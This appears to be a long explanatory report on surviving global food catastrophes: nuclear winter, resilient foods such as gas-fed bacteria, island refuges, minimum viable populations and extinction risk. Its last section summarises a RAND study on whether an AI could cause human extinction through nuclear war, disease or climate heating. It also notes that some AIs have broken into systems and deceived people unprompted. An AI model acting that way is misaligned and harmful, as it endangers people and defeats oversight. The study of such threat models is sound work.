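CEARCH gives a 20% chance that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. It averaged three estimates of 60%, 9% and 0.04%. A commenter pointed out that an average that gives more weight to very low estimates comes out below 4%. The probability affects how much money is worth spending on preparation, but not how many people the foods could feed during a nuclear winter.

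The doubt about the remedies matters more here. People know how to make each of these foods, but when CEARCH wrote, nobody had run a pilot study to find out what would go wrong if production expanded rapidly. CEARCH also lists reasons governments might never use them, such as damaged infrastructure, politics and economic collapse. It estimates that a $23 million pilot study of one food would reduce famine deaths in a disaster by 0.66%, or about 16 million people. The figure is low partly because it counts only the difference the study itself would make, and CEARCH admits that the estimate relies heavily on judgement.

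ALLFED's researchers concede much of this in their papers. Rivers and colleagues say their figures depend on research and trial plants that don't exist yet. The group has also made more modest claims in some later work, including the growth-chamber trial that exposed a weakness in its crop models and Asal and colleagues' bleak results for poor countries. The remaining disagreement is about how well people would cooperate, which crop models can't settle.

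CEARCH thinks the new foods would hardly matter in milder disasters, because eating animal feed, rationing and moving crops could in theory feed everyone more cheaply. Another commenter objected that a large eruption could still leave billions hungry if they couldn't pay. CEARCH replied that it was assuming good global coordination, including massive food aid or loans.

The criticism does much more to weaken the case that resilient foods could prevent famine than the case that they could prevent extinction. In the model, resilient foods feed about 1.3 billion extra people without trade, and even 1% of that would be 13 million people.

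### What governments have prepared

Governments have prepared very little. In 2025, García Martínez and colleagues found "little to no preparation" to replace food production after a sudden loss. ALLFED published a proposal for the United States in 2022, and researchers have since written one for Argentina, but as of late 2026 most existing plans are still advice from researchers. Nobody has worked out how countries would keep trading food after a nuclear war.

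Some of the most useful preparations would be changes to the law. Rivers and colleagues think that unless laws were ready to stop them, farmers and fuel companies would keep using grain for animal feed and biofuel for the first 6 to 12 months, because it would still be profitable. Giving people priority from the start raises the share of people fed from 37% to 51%, a difference of more than a billion people. García Martínez and colleagues suggest writing biofuel laws so that fuel plants stop buying grain when prices are very high. The grain they normally use would then act as an emergency reserve that nobody has to store. CEARCH considered campaigning to change World Trade Organization rules that hinder food stockpiling.

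Other preparations are practical, such as testing how fast slaughterhouses could switch from one kind of animal to another, or how long a paper mill would take to start making sugar. Rivers and colleagues' resilient-food figures assume research and pilot plants that they estimate would cost $30 million to $300 million. Someone would have to spend that money before the disaster.

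## Could a country live with no agriculture at all?

A rich industrial country could probably make enough food without farming, but its stored food might run out before it had built the factories. Most of the foods that could help in a nuclear winter still come from plants, so they would fail if nothing grew. Richards (2025) examines this extreme case for the United States in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*. The paper assumes that all crops die at once and none can grow again. There is no fishing, hunting or foreign trade, and even dead plants are unusable. But the disaster hurts nobody directly, and every power station and factory still works.

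Richards wrote most of the study in late 2023, so some of its figures are out of date. The study doesn't specify a cause for the disaster, and any real disaster this severe would probably damage more than farms. The United States is the test case because it has large food stocks and makes most kinds of industrial goods itself, so if it couldn't feed itself this way, probably no country could.

### How long stored food would last

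American food stocks are lowest in September, just before farmers harvest maize and soybeans. If everyone ate 2,100 kcal a day, the food in the country at that point would last as follows.

| Food | Days, if none spoils or goes to waste | Days, after likely waste and spoilage |
|---|---|---|
| Stored crops | 709 | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 32 | 24 |
| Live animals | 165 | 44 |
| Total | 906 | 685 |

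The least certain figure is for live animals. Without feed they would starve within days, and slaughterhouses couldn't keep up because the country has nearly three times as many cattle as it kills in a year. Richards guesses that people could save about 30% of the meat.

The crops in storage in December could alone feed Americans for almost 70 months. One autumn's harvest adds about four years of food because Americans eat only 17% of the calories their country produces. Most of the rest goes to exports, animal feed and fuel. If people learned in September that the crops would die in December, they could start rationing at once and still bring in the harvest, and would then have about 100 months of crops.

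More fishing could add about a month of food if the disaster spares the sea, and sugar made from wood could add about three months if dead trees remain usable. Together, they would stretch the September stock to roughly 26 months.

The estimate leaves out the food in people's kitchens and the fat on their bodies. The average American adult could lose about 30 kg and still be at the low end of a healthy weight, and 30 kg of fat holds more energy than 100 days of food. On the other hand, Richards assumes that the country immediately stops feeding grain to animals, making biofuel and exporting food, which no government could do. The study treats these errors as roughly cancelling out.

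### Food from natural gas

Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. They get both their energy and their carbon from it, so they need no sunlight and nothing from a farm. *Microbial conversion of waste gases into single-cell protein* (2023) describes them and a second group that gets its energy from hydrogen. People call the harvested bacteria single-cell protein, although they also contain fat and other nutrients.

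A factory grows the bacteria in large steel tanks of water. Operators feed in natural gas, oxygen, ammonia and minerals, and run chillers to remove the heat the bacteria give off. They then separate the cells from the liquid, heat them and dry them to a powder. Heating reduces the bacteria's high DNA and RNA content, which can cause gout and kidney stones in people who eat a lot of it. Companies already sell the powder, without this heat treatment, as feed for fish and livestock.

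The powder contains nearly 4,000 kcal per kilogram, so a person who ate nothing else would need a little over half a kilogram a day. For the whole country, the sum goes like this:

- food needed: 332 million people × 2,100 kcal × 365 days ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴ kcal a year
- powder: about 64 million tonnes, or 73 million to allow for 13% waste
- factories: about 704, each making 104,000 tonnes a year
- building cost: 704 × $752 million ≈ $530 billion, or 1.9% of a year's national income

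The bacteria would consume about 13% of the natural gas the country now produces, and running the factories would raise this to about 16%. The factories would also use about 6% of the country's electricity. Richards calculates that American gas reserves could feed the population for more than five centuries if nobody used gas for anything else. At today's rate of extraction, the reserves would last less than a century.

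### Indoor farms and synthetic food

Growing crops under lamps instead would take far too much electricity. A kilogram of wheat from an efficient indoor farm needs about 393 kilowatt-hours and contains 3,320 kcal, so only about 1% of the electricity ends up as energy in the food. Feeding the country would take 77 million tonnes of wheat a year and almost seven times the electricity the country generates, not counting heating or cooling. A kilogram of bacterial powder needs only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, because most of its energy comes from the gas.

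Richards compares several other foods by asking what each would take if it had to supply every calorie.

| Food | What feeding the United States would take |
|---|---|
| Bacteria fed on natural gas | 16% of its gas and 6% of its electricity |
| Crops under lamps | Almost 7 times its electricity |
| Crops in sealed greenhouses | About 125% of its electricity |
| Algae under lamps | 1.7 times its electricity |
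| Algae in clear tubes outdoors | Under 20% of its electricity, but 2 to 35 times its potassium fertiliser |
| Sugar made from carbon dioxide | A third of its electricity at best, and more realistically 1.7 times |
| Fat made from natural gas | About 8% of its gas, but twice its chlorine |
| Bacteria fed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide | 3 times its hydrogen and 2.7 times the carbon dioxide it captures |

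The greenhouses need so much power because they have to keep out whatever killed the crops outside, so they can't be ventilated by opening the windows. If darkness or cold had killed the crops, there would be nothing to keep out, but the greenhouses would have too little light or warmth.

Synthetic fat has the longest history. Germany made "coal butter" during the Second World War, and some soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kcal of it a day. The process needs glycerol, which American factories get from crop-based biodiesel. Chemists can make glycerol from fossil fuels instead, but this requires extra chlorine. Synthetic protein is much further off. Of the nine amino acids that people must get from food, industry makes only one without using living things.

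The comparison favours foods whose ingredients the country already makes in large enough amounts. Richards acknowledges that this test can reject a good option. Hydrogen-fed bacteria fail it, even though the factories to supply their hydrogen and carbon dioxide would add only about 11% to the cost of the rest.

### Building the factories in time

Synonym Bio, a company that helps plan and finance biological manufacturing, produced a useful schedule for one factory. Its engineers asked American suppliers how long each major piece of equipment would take to deliver. Richards then estimated how much faster the work could go in an emergency.

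| | Months |
|---|---|
| September food stock | about 22 |
| September stock with extra fish and wood sugar | about 26 |
| Crops in store in December | almost 70 |
| Rushed factory, if engineers have built a similar one | 22.4 |
| Rushed factory, first of its kind | 28.8 |
| Factory at normal speed, if engineers have built a similar one | about 42 |
| Factory at normal speed, first of its kind | almost 50 |

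If the disaster struck in December, the country could build the factories in time even at the normal pace, but if it struck in September, they wouldn't be ready in time unless almost everything went right. The rushed schedules assume that crews work around the clock and cut construction time by two-thirds, that suppliers deliver sooner, and that officials waive all permits. Richards admits having no strong justification for these assumptions. The schedules are also for a single factory, while the country would be trying to build about 700 at once.

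Not everyone would starve if the factories were a few months late. Spread over 28.8 months, the September stock would provide about 1,640 kcal a day for each person. Fish and wood sugar would raise the ration to about 1,900 kcal, close to the 1,911 that Xia and colleagues allow each survivor. If the first factories took 50 months, the stock could feed fewer than half of the population until then.

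The factories wouldn't all have to open on the same day either. Suppose two months of stored food remained when half of them started producing food. The stock would then have to cover only half of the country's needs, so it would last four months.

### Equipment and materials

Richards checks whether American industry could make the equipment by comparing its cost with a year's sales in industries that make similar things. The comparison looks encouraging overall, since all the equipment would cost $117 billion, about a third of what makers of metal products sell in a year.

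The detailed list is less encouraging. Measured by value, the country would need 16 times the spray dryers it now makes in a year and more than 60 times the industrial chillers. It would also need more than a year's sales of tanks, centrifuges and cooling towers. These five kinds of equipment account for nearly three-quarters of the bill. The tanks are probably less of a problem than they look, because they are expensive mainly because of their stainless steel, and tank makers already use about three times as much steel as the factories would need.

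The shortage of chillers also makes the electricity estimate less certain. The factories' estimated share of the country's electricity fell from 19% to 6% because Synonym Bio's design uses more efficient chillers. If builders had to take whatever chillers they could get, the factories would need more power.

Other firms could switch to making this equipment, as they have in past emergencies. In 2020, a Ford car-parts plant that had never made a ventilator produced 50,000 of them in five months. In 1940, American carmakers received an order for $9.2 billion of warplanes, which Richards puts at about 0.7% of national income, and filled it within a year. But these efforts relied on existing factories and outside supplies, and nobody has tried to build hundreds of chemical plants in two years with no imports.

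Raw materials look easier to find. The factories would take 53% of a year's stainless steel production. The country mines far too little nickel and chromium to make that much new steel, but it could recycle enough. Ammonia is scarcer, since the bacteria would need about three times what the country produces. Even if other nitrogen fertilisers could replace it, there would be enough for only 93% of the food. The shortfall is less worrying than it sounds, because fields would no longer need fertiliser and a less protein-rich strain would use less nitrogen. The imported sensors that control the tanks could be a real problem, and Richards leaves that question open.

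### Living on bacteria

The powder is a poor diet by itself, since companies developed it to add protein to animal feed. A person who lived on it would eat about 380 grams of protein a day, roughly three and a half times the recommended long-term limit for someone at the low end of a healthy weight. Inuit men historically ate almost as much protein, but they also ate more food overall. The diet would also supply about five times the recommended limit of copper. Some researchers think that limit is too strict, but one man who took less copper each day than this diet would supply reportedly needed a liver transplant.

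The powder seems to lack the essential fats, omega-3 and omega-6, and it contains too little vitamin A and E, hardly any fibre and no known vitamin C. There are plausible remedies for most of this:

- Replacing a third of the calories with sugar would cut the protein and copper by a third.
- Factories already make vitamin C from sugar, and the sugar in storage could in theory supply enough for 40 years.
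- Engineers could choose or modify strains to contain less copper and more vitamin A.
- About 43 to 72 grams a day of duckweed, a small floating plant, would provide enough omega-3.

Duckweed would have to grow in sealed tanks if the disaster had also killed water plants. Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026) says the European Food Safety Authority has cleared duckweed as food, so people in Europe may be able to get used to eating it before a disaster.

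If wood were usable, converted paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants could turn it into enough sugar to supply about half of the country's calories. Some of that sugar could feed the edible fungus in Quorn, a meat substitute that people have eaten for decades. The fungus contains omega-3.

Richards describes these diets as theoretical and doesn't know how long a whole population could live on an incomplete one. Stored soybeans and soybean oil hold about a year's supply of omega-6 but only six weeks' supply of omega-3, so the country could need supplements before all the factories were ready. A bad diet would probably cause widespread illness but would kill far fewer people than having no food.

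### Whether industry and order would hold

The plan depends on people continuing to work for two years as food stocks shrink. Gas workers, steelworkers and engineers would have to trust that their rations would keep coming. States with full grain silos would have to share the grain with states that had none. If families hoarded food or armed groups seized it, the stock would run out sooner for everyone else. If enough workers left their jobs, the factories would open late.

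Richards allows for this only roughly, with a 25% chance that institutions fail. That may be too low for a disaster in which everyone knows the food could run out in 22 months. Most events that could kill every crop would also harm people or machines, through war, disease or a failure of the power grid.

Assuming no trade makes the problem harder because American factories would lose imported parts, but easier because the country would keep all its grain. Most of the world would be starving, so the country might have to defend that grain by force.

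### Other countries

Most countries would have less time than the United States. India, Pakistan and Nigeria have about four months of food and Bangladesh has less than three, based on the same annual figures that put the United States at 18.5 months. Canada has more than four years. Some of these figures are unreliable. Indonesia has 20 months of food according to one official source, but only four according to another.

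An appendix to the study guesses the chance that each of 15 well-placed countries could replace farming before its stocks ran out.

| Country | Chance of feeding its whole population |
|---|---|
| United States, Canada | 45% |
| Saudi Arabia, Australia, Finland, Norway, New Zealand | 20% |
| Kazakhstan | 15% |
| Argentina, China, Qatar, Libya | 10% |
| Israel, Russia, Kuwait | 5% |

Richards stresses that these are guesses. For the United States, the starting point is a 30% chance of success each for microbes fed on gas, synthetic fat and algae, and 35% for food from wood. Each chance then shrinks by 35% to allow for unforeseen technical problems, so 30% becomes 19.5% and 35% becomes about 23%. If the four succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

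1 − (0.805³ × 0.77) ≈ 60%,

and the 25% allowance for institutional failure brings it down to 45%.

That is probably too high for the strict scenario. Food from wood is possible only if dead trees are usable, and the same calculation without food from wood gives about 36%. The four foods would also compete for steel, power and engineers, so a problem with one would often affect the others.

The chance that at least one of the 15 countries succeeds is higher. It would be about 95% if their outcomes were independent, but only 45%, the same as for the best-placed countries, if they all depended on the same unknowns. Richards expects the outcomes to be closely linked, which puts the chance nearer 45%. Trade could raise every country's chances, since one might have gas and another the factories to make chillers.

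### What companies can make now

The industry that would have to expand is still small, mainly because ordinary feed is cheap. According to a study reported by Stanford University (2021), methane captured in the United States could profitably supply all the world's fishmeal if methane-fed protein became 20% cheaper to produce. Without a profitable market, few factories exist and few engineers learn to build them.

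Hydrogen-fed bacteria are closer than methane-fed bacteria to becoming ordinary human food. Singapore had approved one hydrogen-fed product when Richards wrote, and the European Food Safety Authority has since backed Solein, a protein made by Solar Foods, according to Protein Report. Methane-fed products were not yet on track for approval as human food when ALLFED published its undated page *high tech solutions*, but ALLFED expected that to change soon. Governments could waive approval in an emergency, but they would still want to know that the food was safe.

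Funding and experience are growing slowly. Biosphere (2026), an American manufacturing company, has bought NovoNutrients, which developed protein made from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. NovoNutrients had raised a little over $22 million in nine years, about 3% of the cost of one factory in Richards's plan. It had tested its reactors in shipping containers and designed a larger pilot plant. Biosphere also has a $9 million agreement with the US Army to develop small units that could make food in harsh places. If these units can run without a long supply chain, they could be more useful for feeding survivors than for feeding a nation.

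The Danish company Unibio, whose product supplied much of the study's data on nutrition, is now working to make an ingredient of synthetic rubber in its reactors, according to BioVerde and Unibio (2026). If that business grew, the world would have more gas-fed tanks that could switch to food in an emergency. Aarhus University's *University spin-out sets out to turn CO₂ into food protein* (2026) describes another Danish company, started by researchers to make yeast protein with carbon dioxide and hydrogen.

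A newer method uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into chemicals, including ethanol and acetate, and feeds them to an edible fungus. WashU's *Edible protein made from waste C02, artificial photosynthesis* (2026) reports that the method turns 4.35% of the energy in sunlight into edible material, about nine times as much as soybeans do. If the solar panels in that calculation are about 20% efficient, the later steps are also about 20% efficient, and feeding the United States this way would take roughly a third of the country's electricity. The method is far more efficient than growing wheat under lamps, and it needs no fossil fuel. It has so far been shown only in the laboratory, and the researchers are only now planning a product.

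### From feeding a country to preventing extinction

Richards asks whether a country could feed everyone. A country that couldn't could still feed many people, because each factory would supply about 470,000. If the United States finished only seven of its 704 factories, they could feed about 3.3 million people for as long as they had gas, power, ammonia and spare parts.

Stored food would also last longer as the population fell. The September stock that feeds 332 million people for 685 days could feed a tenth of them for almost 19 years. Some of it would spoil, but maize and wheat can keep for more than a decade in very good storage. The survivors would then have time to build factories, even slowly, if enough of them knew how.

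So where industry survives, people could still make food without farming. Gas-fed bacteria would grow just as well in complete darkness, so they could also help after an asteroid impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Only people who have lost the use of machines would need sunlight and living plants, and those people would have far fewer ways to make food.

An adversary would therefore try to disrupt industry, which Richards's scenario assumes is unharmed by whatever kills the crops. If it could keep doing so, it would not need to destroy every factory at once, because the factories would feed people only while their supplies kept arriving. If it prevented the country from replacing farms with factories, people would have only their stored food, which after a September disaster would feed the whole population for less than two years.

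## Who would survive if most people starved?

If a country could not replace its farms before its food stores ran out, most of its people would starve. The most likely survivors are people on islands that still grew enough food, subsistence farmers in places that stayed warm enough for crops, and small groups with large grain stores they did not have to share. To prevent extinction, some of them would have to survive the first few years and then keep having children for generations. They could do this without rebuilding industry, but they would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

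### Islands that could still feed themselves

The sea loses heat slowly, which keeps islands milder, and few remote islands are likely targets in a nuclear war. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson estimated how much food 38 island nations could produce in a nuclear winter. They took each country's food production per person in 2013, reduced it by the percentage that Xia and colleagues had calculated, and checked whether at least 2,200 kcal per person per day remained. Five countries met that threshold after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot.

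| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | After a 150 Tg war | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

Boyd and Wilson revised some of their figures before publishing the final paper, but the same five countries passed, according to the University of Otago (2023). The test is strict because a country fails if it cannot feed everyone. Indonesia failed with 1,854 kcal per person per day, but that food would still be enough for about 230 million people if they shared it well.

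The researchers then compared eight islands on 13 factors that might help a society stay intact, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, military spending and health security. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The scores are a rough guide at best, because they give every factor equal weight and some factors, such as the share of people who use the internet, measure how well a rich country works in normal times. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands ranked below the top three, yet people there might cope better without imports because many still live partly in traditional ways.

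*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, asteroid impacts, blackouts and pandemics, also favours Australia, but it found no place that was resilient to all of these disasters. The qualities that help in one disaster often hurt in another. Islands are easy to isolate but tend to lack industry, and many have volcanoes or low coasts that a tsunami could flood. Australia has food, coal, gas and a large interior, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

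Jehn and colleagues ranked countries partly by counting how often the documents they reviewed mentioned each one, and partly by their own inference. Their review adds less independent support for Australia and New Zealand than its size suggests, because a country can do well in such a count by being studied a lot, and because Boyd co-wrote the review.

### New Zealand's crops and missing fuel

New Zealand normally exports almost four times as much food as its own people eat. After a nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the exports alone would still cover 165% of the population's needs, but most of that food is milk products. Lorries have to collect milk every day and take it to large factories, and the country imports all its refined fuel now that its only oil refinery has closed.

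Boyd and Wilson list many other goods that would run short if ships stopped coming, including lubricating oil, tyre rubber, valves, fertiliser and electronics. New Zealand can't make many of the spare parts its farms and food factories need, and it often flies in foreign experts to repair important machinery. Some major banks keep their data abroad. Jehn and colleagues write that islands could quickly run out of fuel and medicines. People who depend on an imported drug could die even if they had plenty of food.

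Frost-resistant crops would be simpler to produce and transport than milk. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates the smallest area of land that could give every New Zealander about 2,080 kcal and 81 grams of protein a day. The best mix is almost all wheat, with carrots on about 3% of the land.

| Scenario | Loss of yield | Land needed, as a share of today's cropland | Share of energy needs that today's frost-resistant crops would meet |
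|---|---|---|---|
| War without a nuclear winter | none | 19% | 74% |
| 5 Tg of soot | 8% | 20% | 69% |
| Severe winter from a 1980s study | 28% | 26% | 54% |
| 150 Tg of soot | 61% | 48% | 29% |

New Zealand has enough land, but it would have to plant far more wheat. Farmers grew 43,500 hectares of wheat in 2021 and would need nearly seven times as much in the worst case. They would also need more seed, some of which they import. Cooling of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, on the South Island, by about 40 days, and might stop grain from ripening in the far south.

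Farmers would also need diesel, fertiliser and pesticides to get these yields. In the model of farming without industry, crops in Oceania lose almost half their yield once these run out. If that loss came on top of the worst nuclear winter, wheat and carrots would need about 92% of today's cropland. New Zealand's loss could be larger, because its wheat yields are among the highest in the world and depend heavily on these supplies.

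Livestock would help, because the main pasture grasses tolerate frost and grow on hills that can't be ploughed. Without lorries, farmers could walk sheep and cattle to a town or railway. Even if people had only today's frost-resistant crops in the worst winter, those crops would meet 29% of New Zealand's dietary energy needs, enough to feed about 1.5 million people.

Boyd and Wilson dispute Ord's view in *The Precipice* that New Zealand would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. They think it could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming. That would be a disaster for New Zealanders, but humanity survived with that kind of farming in the eighteenth century. Boyd and Wilson themselves consider human extinction unlikely in these scenarios.

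### Eating without national industry

Richards examines a much harsher case, in which no crops grow outdoors and society has collapsed. Small groups would first live on grain. The United States has about 8,000 grain stores away from farms, and in September the average one holds enough calories to feed 1,000 people for more than 20 years. Grain can spoil in under a year if it gets warm and damp, but people in the past kept it underground for more than ten years without electricity. So a group that reached a store before everyone else, and protected the grain from damp and thieves, might have a decade to find another source of food.

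Keeping a power station running would be difficult. Important parts last two to five years, and replacements take 8 to 18 months to arrive even now. Backup generators would wear out after one to three years of constant use. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years and need no fuel, but the inverters that convert their current for the grid last only 10 to 15. The average American solar microgrid, a local network that can run apart from the national grid, could power the growth of enough gas-fed bacteria to feed about 2,800 people. Survivors would still need tanks to grow the bacteria in, the gas, and minerals such as magnesium, which the United States mines at only one site.

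Without electricity, the choice narrows to foods like these.

| Food | What one person would need for a year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oyster mushrooms grown on logs | 5–10 tonnes of wood | The first harvest takes about six months, and crops often fail |
| Termites | 2–3 tonnes of wood | More than 100 mature colonies, which take about five years to grow |
| Duckweed in unfertilised ponds | 1,000–10,000 m² of water | Pests and a lack of nitrogen |
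| Seafood | A complete diet, including the organs | Few people know how to catch and prepare it all |

In one of the studies behind the mushroom estimate, 30% of the trials produced nothing. Seafood has the best record of sustaining people, since some Arctic peoples lived almost entirely on it, but it would be available only if sea life survived.

A few industrial sites could feed many more people if a town could keep them working. The largest American plant that makes ethanol from inedible plant matter, in Iowa, produces enough sugar to meet the calorie needs of about 1.2 million people. Richards estimates that it has only about 22 workers, assuming that staff numbers rise in proportion to output. But sugar contains no protein or vitamins, and growing edible fungus on it would cut the number of people fed to under 400,000. The plant could need about 236,000 tonnes of sulphuric acid a year,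 which would be hard to deliver without trains or lorries.

Richards estimates that half of the dead wood would rot away in about 14 years, and at that rate less than 1% would remain after a century. People could therefore live on mushrooms and termites for decades, but their descendants would need food from living plants or the sea. Richards considers long-term survival in this scenario far from guaranteed. The prospects are much better after a nuclear winter, because ordinary farming can eventually resume.

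### How small a population can be

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist over generations. Its size depends on the chance of survival required and the period considered. For example, biologists might require a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which is about 1,000 years for people.

Small populations lose genetic variety because some people have no children and their versions of genes disappear. If a population has *N* breeding adults who pair at random, the share of its variety that remains after *t* generations is about

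(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*.

| Breeding adults | Left after 10 generations | Left after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

When relatives in a small group have children together, harmful genes that usually stay hidden cause more illness and infertility. But inbreeding takes generations to do serious damage, and bad luck can wipe out a small group much sooner. In a village of 50, one boat accident could drown most of the young men, or nearly all the babies born in a decade could be boys. Disasters are also more dangerous to small groups. Two epidemics that each killed half the population would leave 25 people out of 100, but 1,250 out of 5,000.

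Estimates of the smallest population that can survive long term vary widely. Under a rule from around 1980, a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve its ability to adapt. In 2014, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argued that both numbers should be at least doubled. In 2007, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook pooled estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals.

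People often put the minimum at a few thousand because breeding adults are only part of a population. Children and old people don't count, and some adults have far more children than others. If a third of the population counted, 1,000 breeding adults would mean 3,000 people, close to the median estimate for other species. Critics of such numbers, including Flather and colleagues in 2011, say estimates differ so much, even within one species, that no single threshold is reliable, so a population of 2,000 might survive and one of 5,000 might still die out.

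Human populations have recovered from a few hundred people. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (Rodriguez, 2020) puts the minimum for recovery at 100 to 1,000 people and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. This is good evidence that inbreeding need not wipe out a small population, but poor evidence about whether one could survive bad luck and disasters, since those 350 people lived among much larger populations that grew food and traded with them.

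Claims about ancient population crashes are even weaker. In 2023, Hu and colleagues used the genes of living people to argue that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding adults around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists have since found that histories without such a crash explain the data at least as well, and they think it was probably an artefact of the method. Archaeologists also object that early humans lived in many parts of Africa and Eurasia at the time. The more famous claim that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humans has also lost most of its support. Even a confirmed crash would be a biased example, because populations that shrank and then died out left no descendants to study.

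### Why collapse alone might not end the species

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each would be to cause extinction within about a generation.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear or impact winter | "Very unlikely" |
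| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with a worse winter and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects that people would fight over food and other goods, and that the smaller number who survived would live for one to ten years on what the dead had left behind. They could use that time to learn to farm, hunt and fish.

People from cities would find it hard to learn to feed themselves. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did, and other well-equipped explorers starved in parts of Australia and Florida where local people ate well. But one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of the surviving farmers to keep the land, tools and skills they need. After the mildest catastrophe, that would very likely be more than 50 million people.

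The other main argument is that survivors would be scattered. A drought or a feud might destroy one group without affecting the others. If each of *n* groups independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^*n*. With 8 million survivors, that gives the following results.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
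| 1,000 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The chances of extinction in the last two rows are alarming only because they assume that a group of a million people is as likely to die out as a village, at 99%, which Rodriguez finds implausible. The same calculation is more worrying when there are few survivors. If 8,000 people remained in eight groups of 1,000, a 99% chance of each group dying out would again make the chance of extinction 92%. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to the climate.

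Estimates of the chance that at least one group would survive depend on the groups' fates being separate. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that links between groups would make the estimates of survival too optimistic. Disease could be one such link. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. An AI that searched for survivors would link the groups' fates much more closely than disease would.

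Rodriguez's judgements are also personal. Rodriguez spent 5 to 10 hours on the part about surviving without food, water and power systems, drawing on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews, and describes the whole study as a first step. But the argument from scattered groups holds even if most of the details are wrong.

### A second disaster

Rodriguez deliberately leaves out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, which other researchers consider the main dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, likewise thinks no single hazard is likely to kill everyone, and that people should worry about several in a row.

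In Kemp's speculative example, the world is 4°C warmer by 2075, and NATO starts spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool it. The spraying raises tensions, and a nuclear war follows. The nuclear winter kills billions and stops the spraying, so once the soot clears, the Earth warms by 4.5°C within decades. Fish stocks have already declined, new diseases spread from animals, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors can't restart the industry they need to cool the planet, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

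Any one chain of events this long is very unlikely, though there are many possible chains. The example shows how a good refuge could fail. New Zealand might feed itself through the nuclear winter and still lose its people to heat and disease decades later, when it no longer had vaccines or fuel.

The survivors would stay vulnerable for longer if their numbers grew slowly. A population of 10,000 would take about 460 years to reach a million if it grew by 1% a year, and 4,600 years if it grew by 0.1%. Over those periods, the natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, which is already a cautious limit, would add up to about 0.5% and 5% respectively. The risk would be higher for a few thousand people on one island, because that limit is based on humans who lived across whole continents.

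Rebuilding industry could take longer than rebuilding the population, if it happened at all. Kemp, like Denkenberger and colleagues, sees the loss of easily reached fuel as an obstacle. In Kemp's example, many survivors also reject industrial technology.

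## Could an AI bring about such a shock on purpose, and keep it going?

After an eruption or during a nuclear winter, the cause of the food shortage would fade, and nothing would hunt the survivors. An AI that wanted people dead could start a similar disaster and then act again if some people survived. As far as anyone knows, no AI in late 2026 has that aim or could carry it out, but some have broken into computer systems and tried to deceive people without being told to do either. How much more capable an AI would need to be depends partly on whether it has to kill everyone in one attempt or can keep trying.

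### The RAND study

The most detailed study of whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team doubted that AI could do it, and tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

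RAND researchers examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's press account, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, reports their conclusions and quotes the study at length. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction, since an AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, but they did not rule it out. They concluded that strong greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole Earth too hot to live on, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

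The hypothesis held for nuclear war, remained open for disease and may have failed for heating. The researchers add that an attacker might combine methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone.

None of the three cases is a direct attack on food, and hunger would result mainly from nuclear winter. The researchers concluded that none of the three would plausibly end in extinction unless someone was trying to cause it. That conclusion covers only the cases they examined, and not, for example, an AI that ruined farmland as a by-product of its own industry.

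### Why all the world's warheads would probably not be enough

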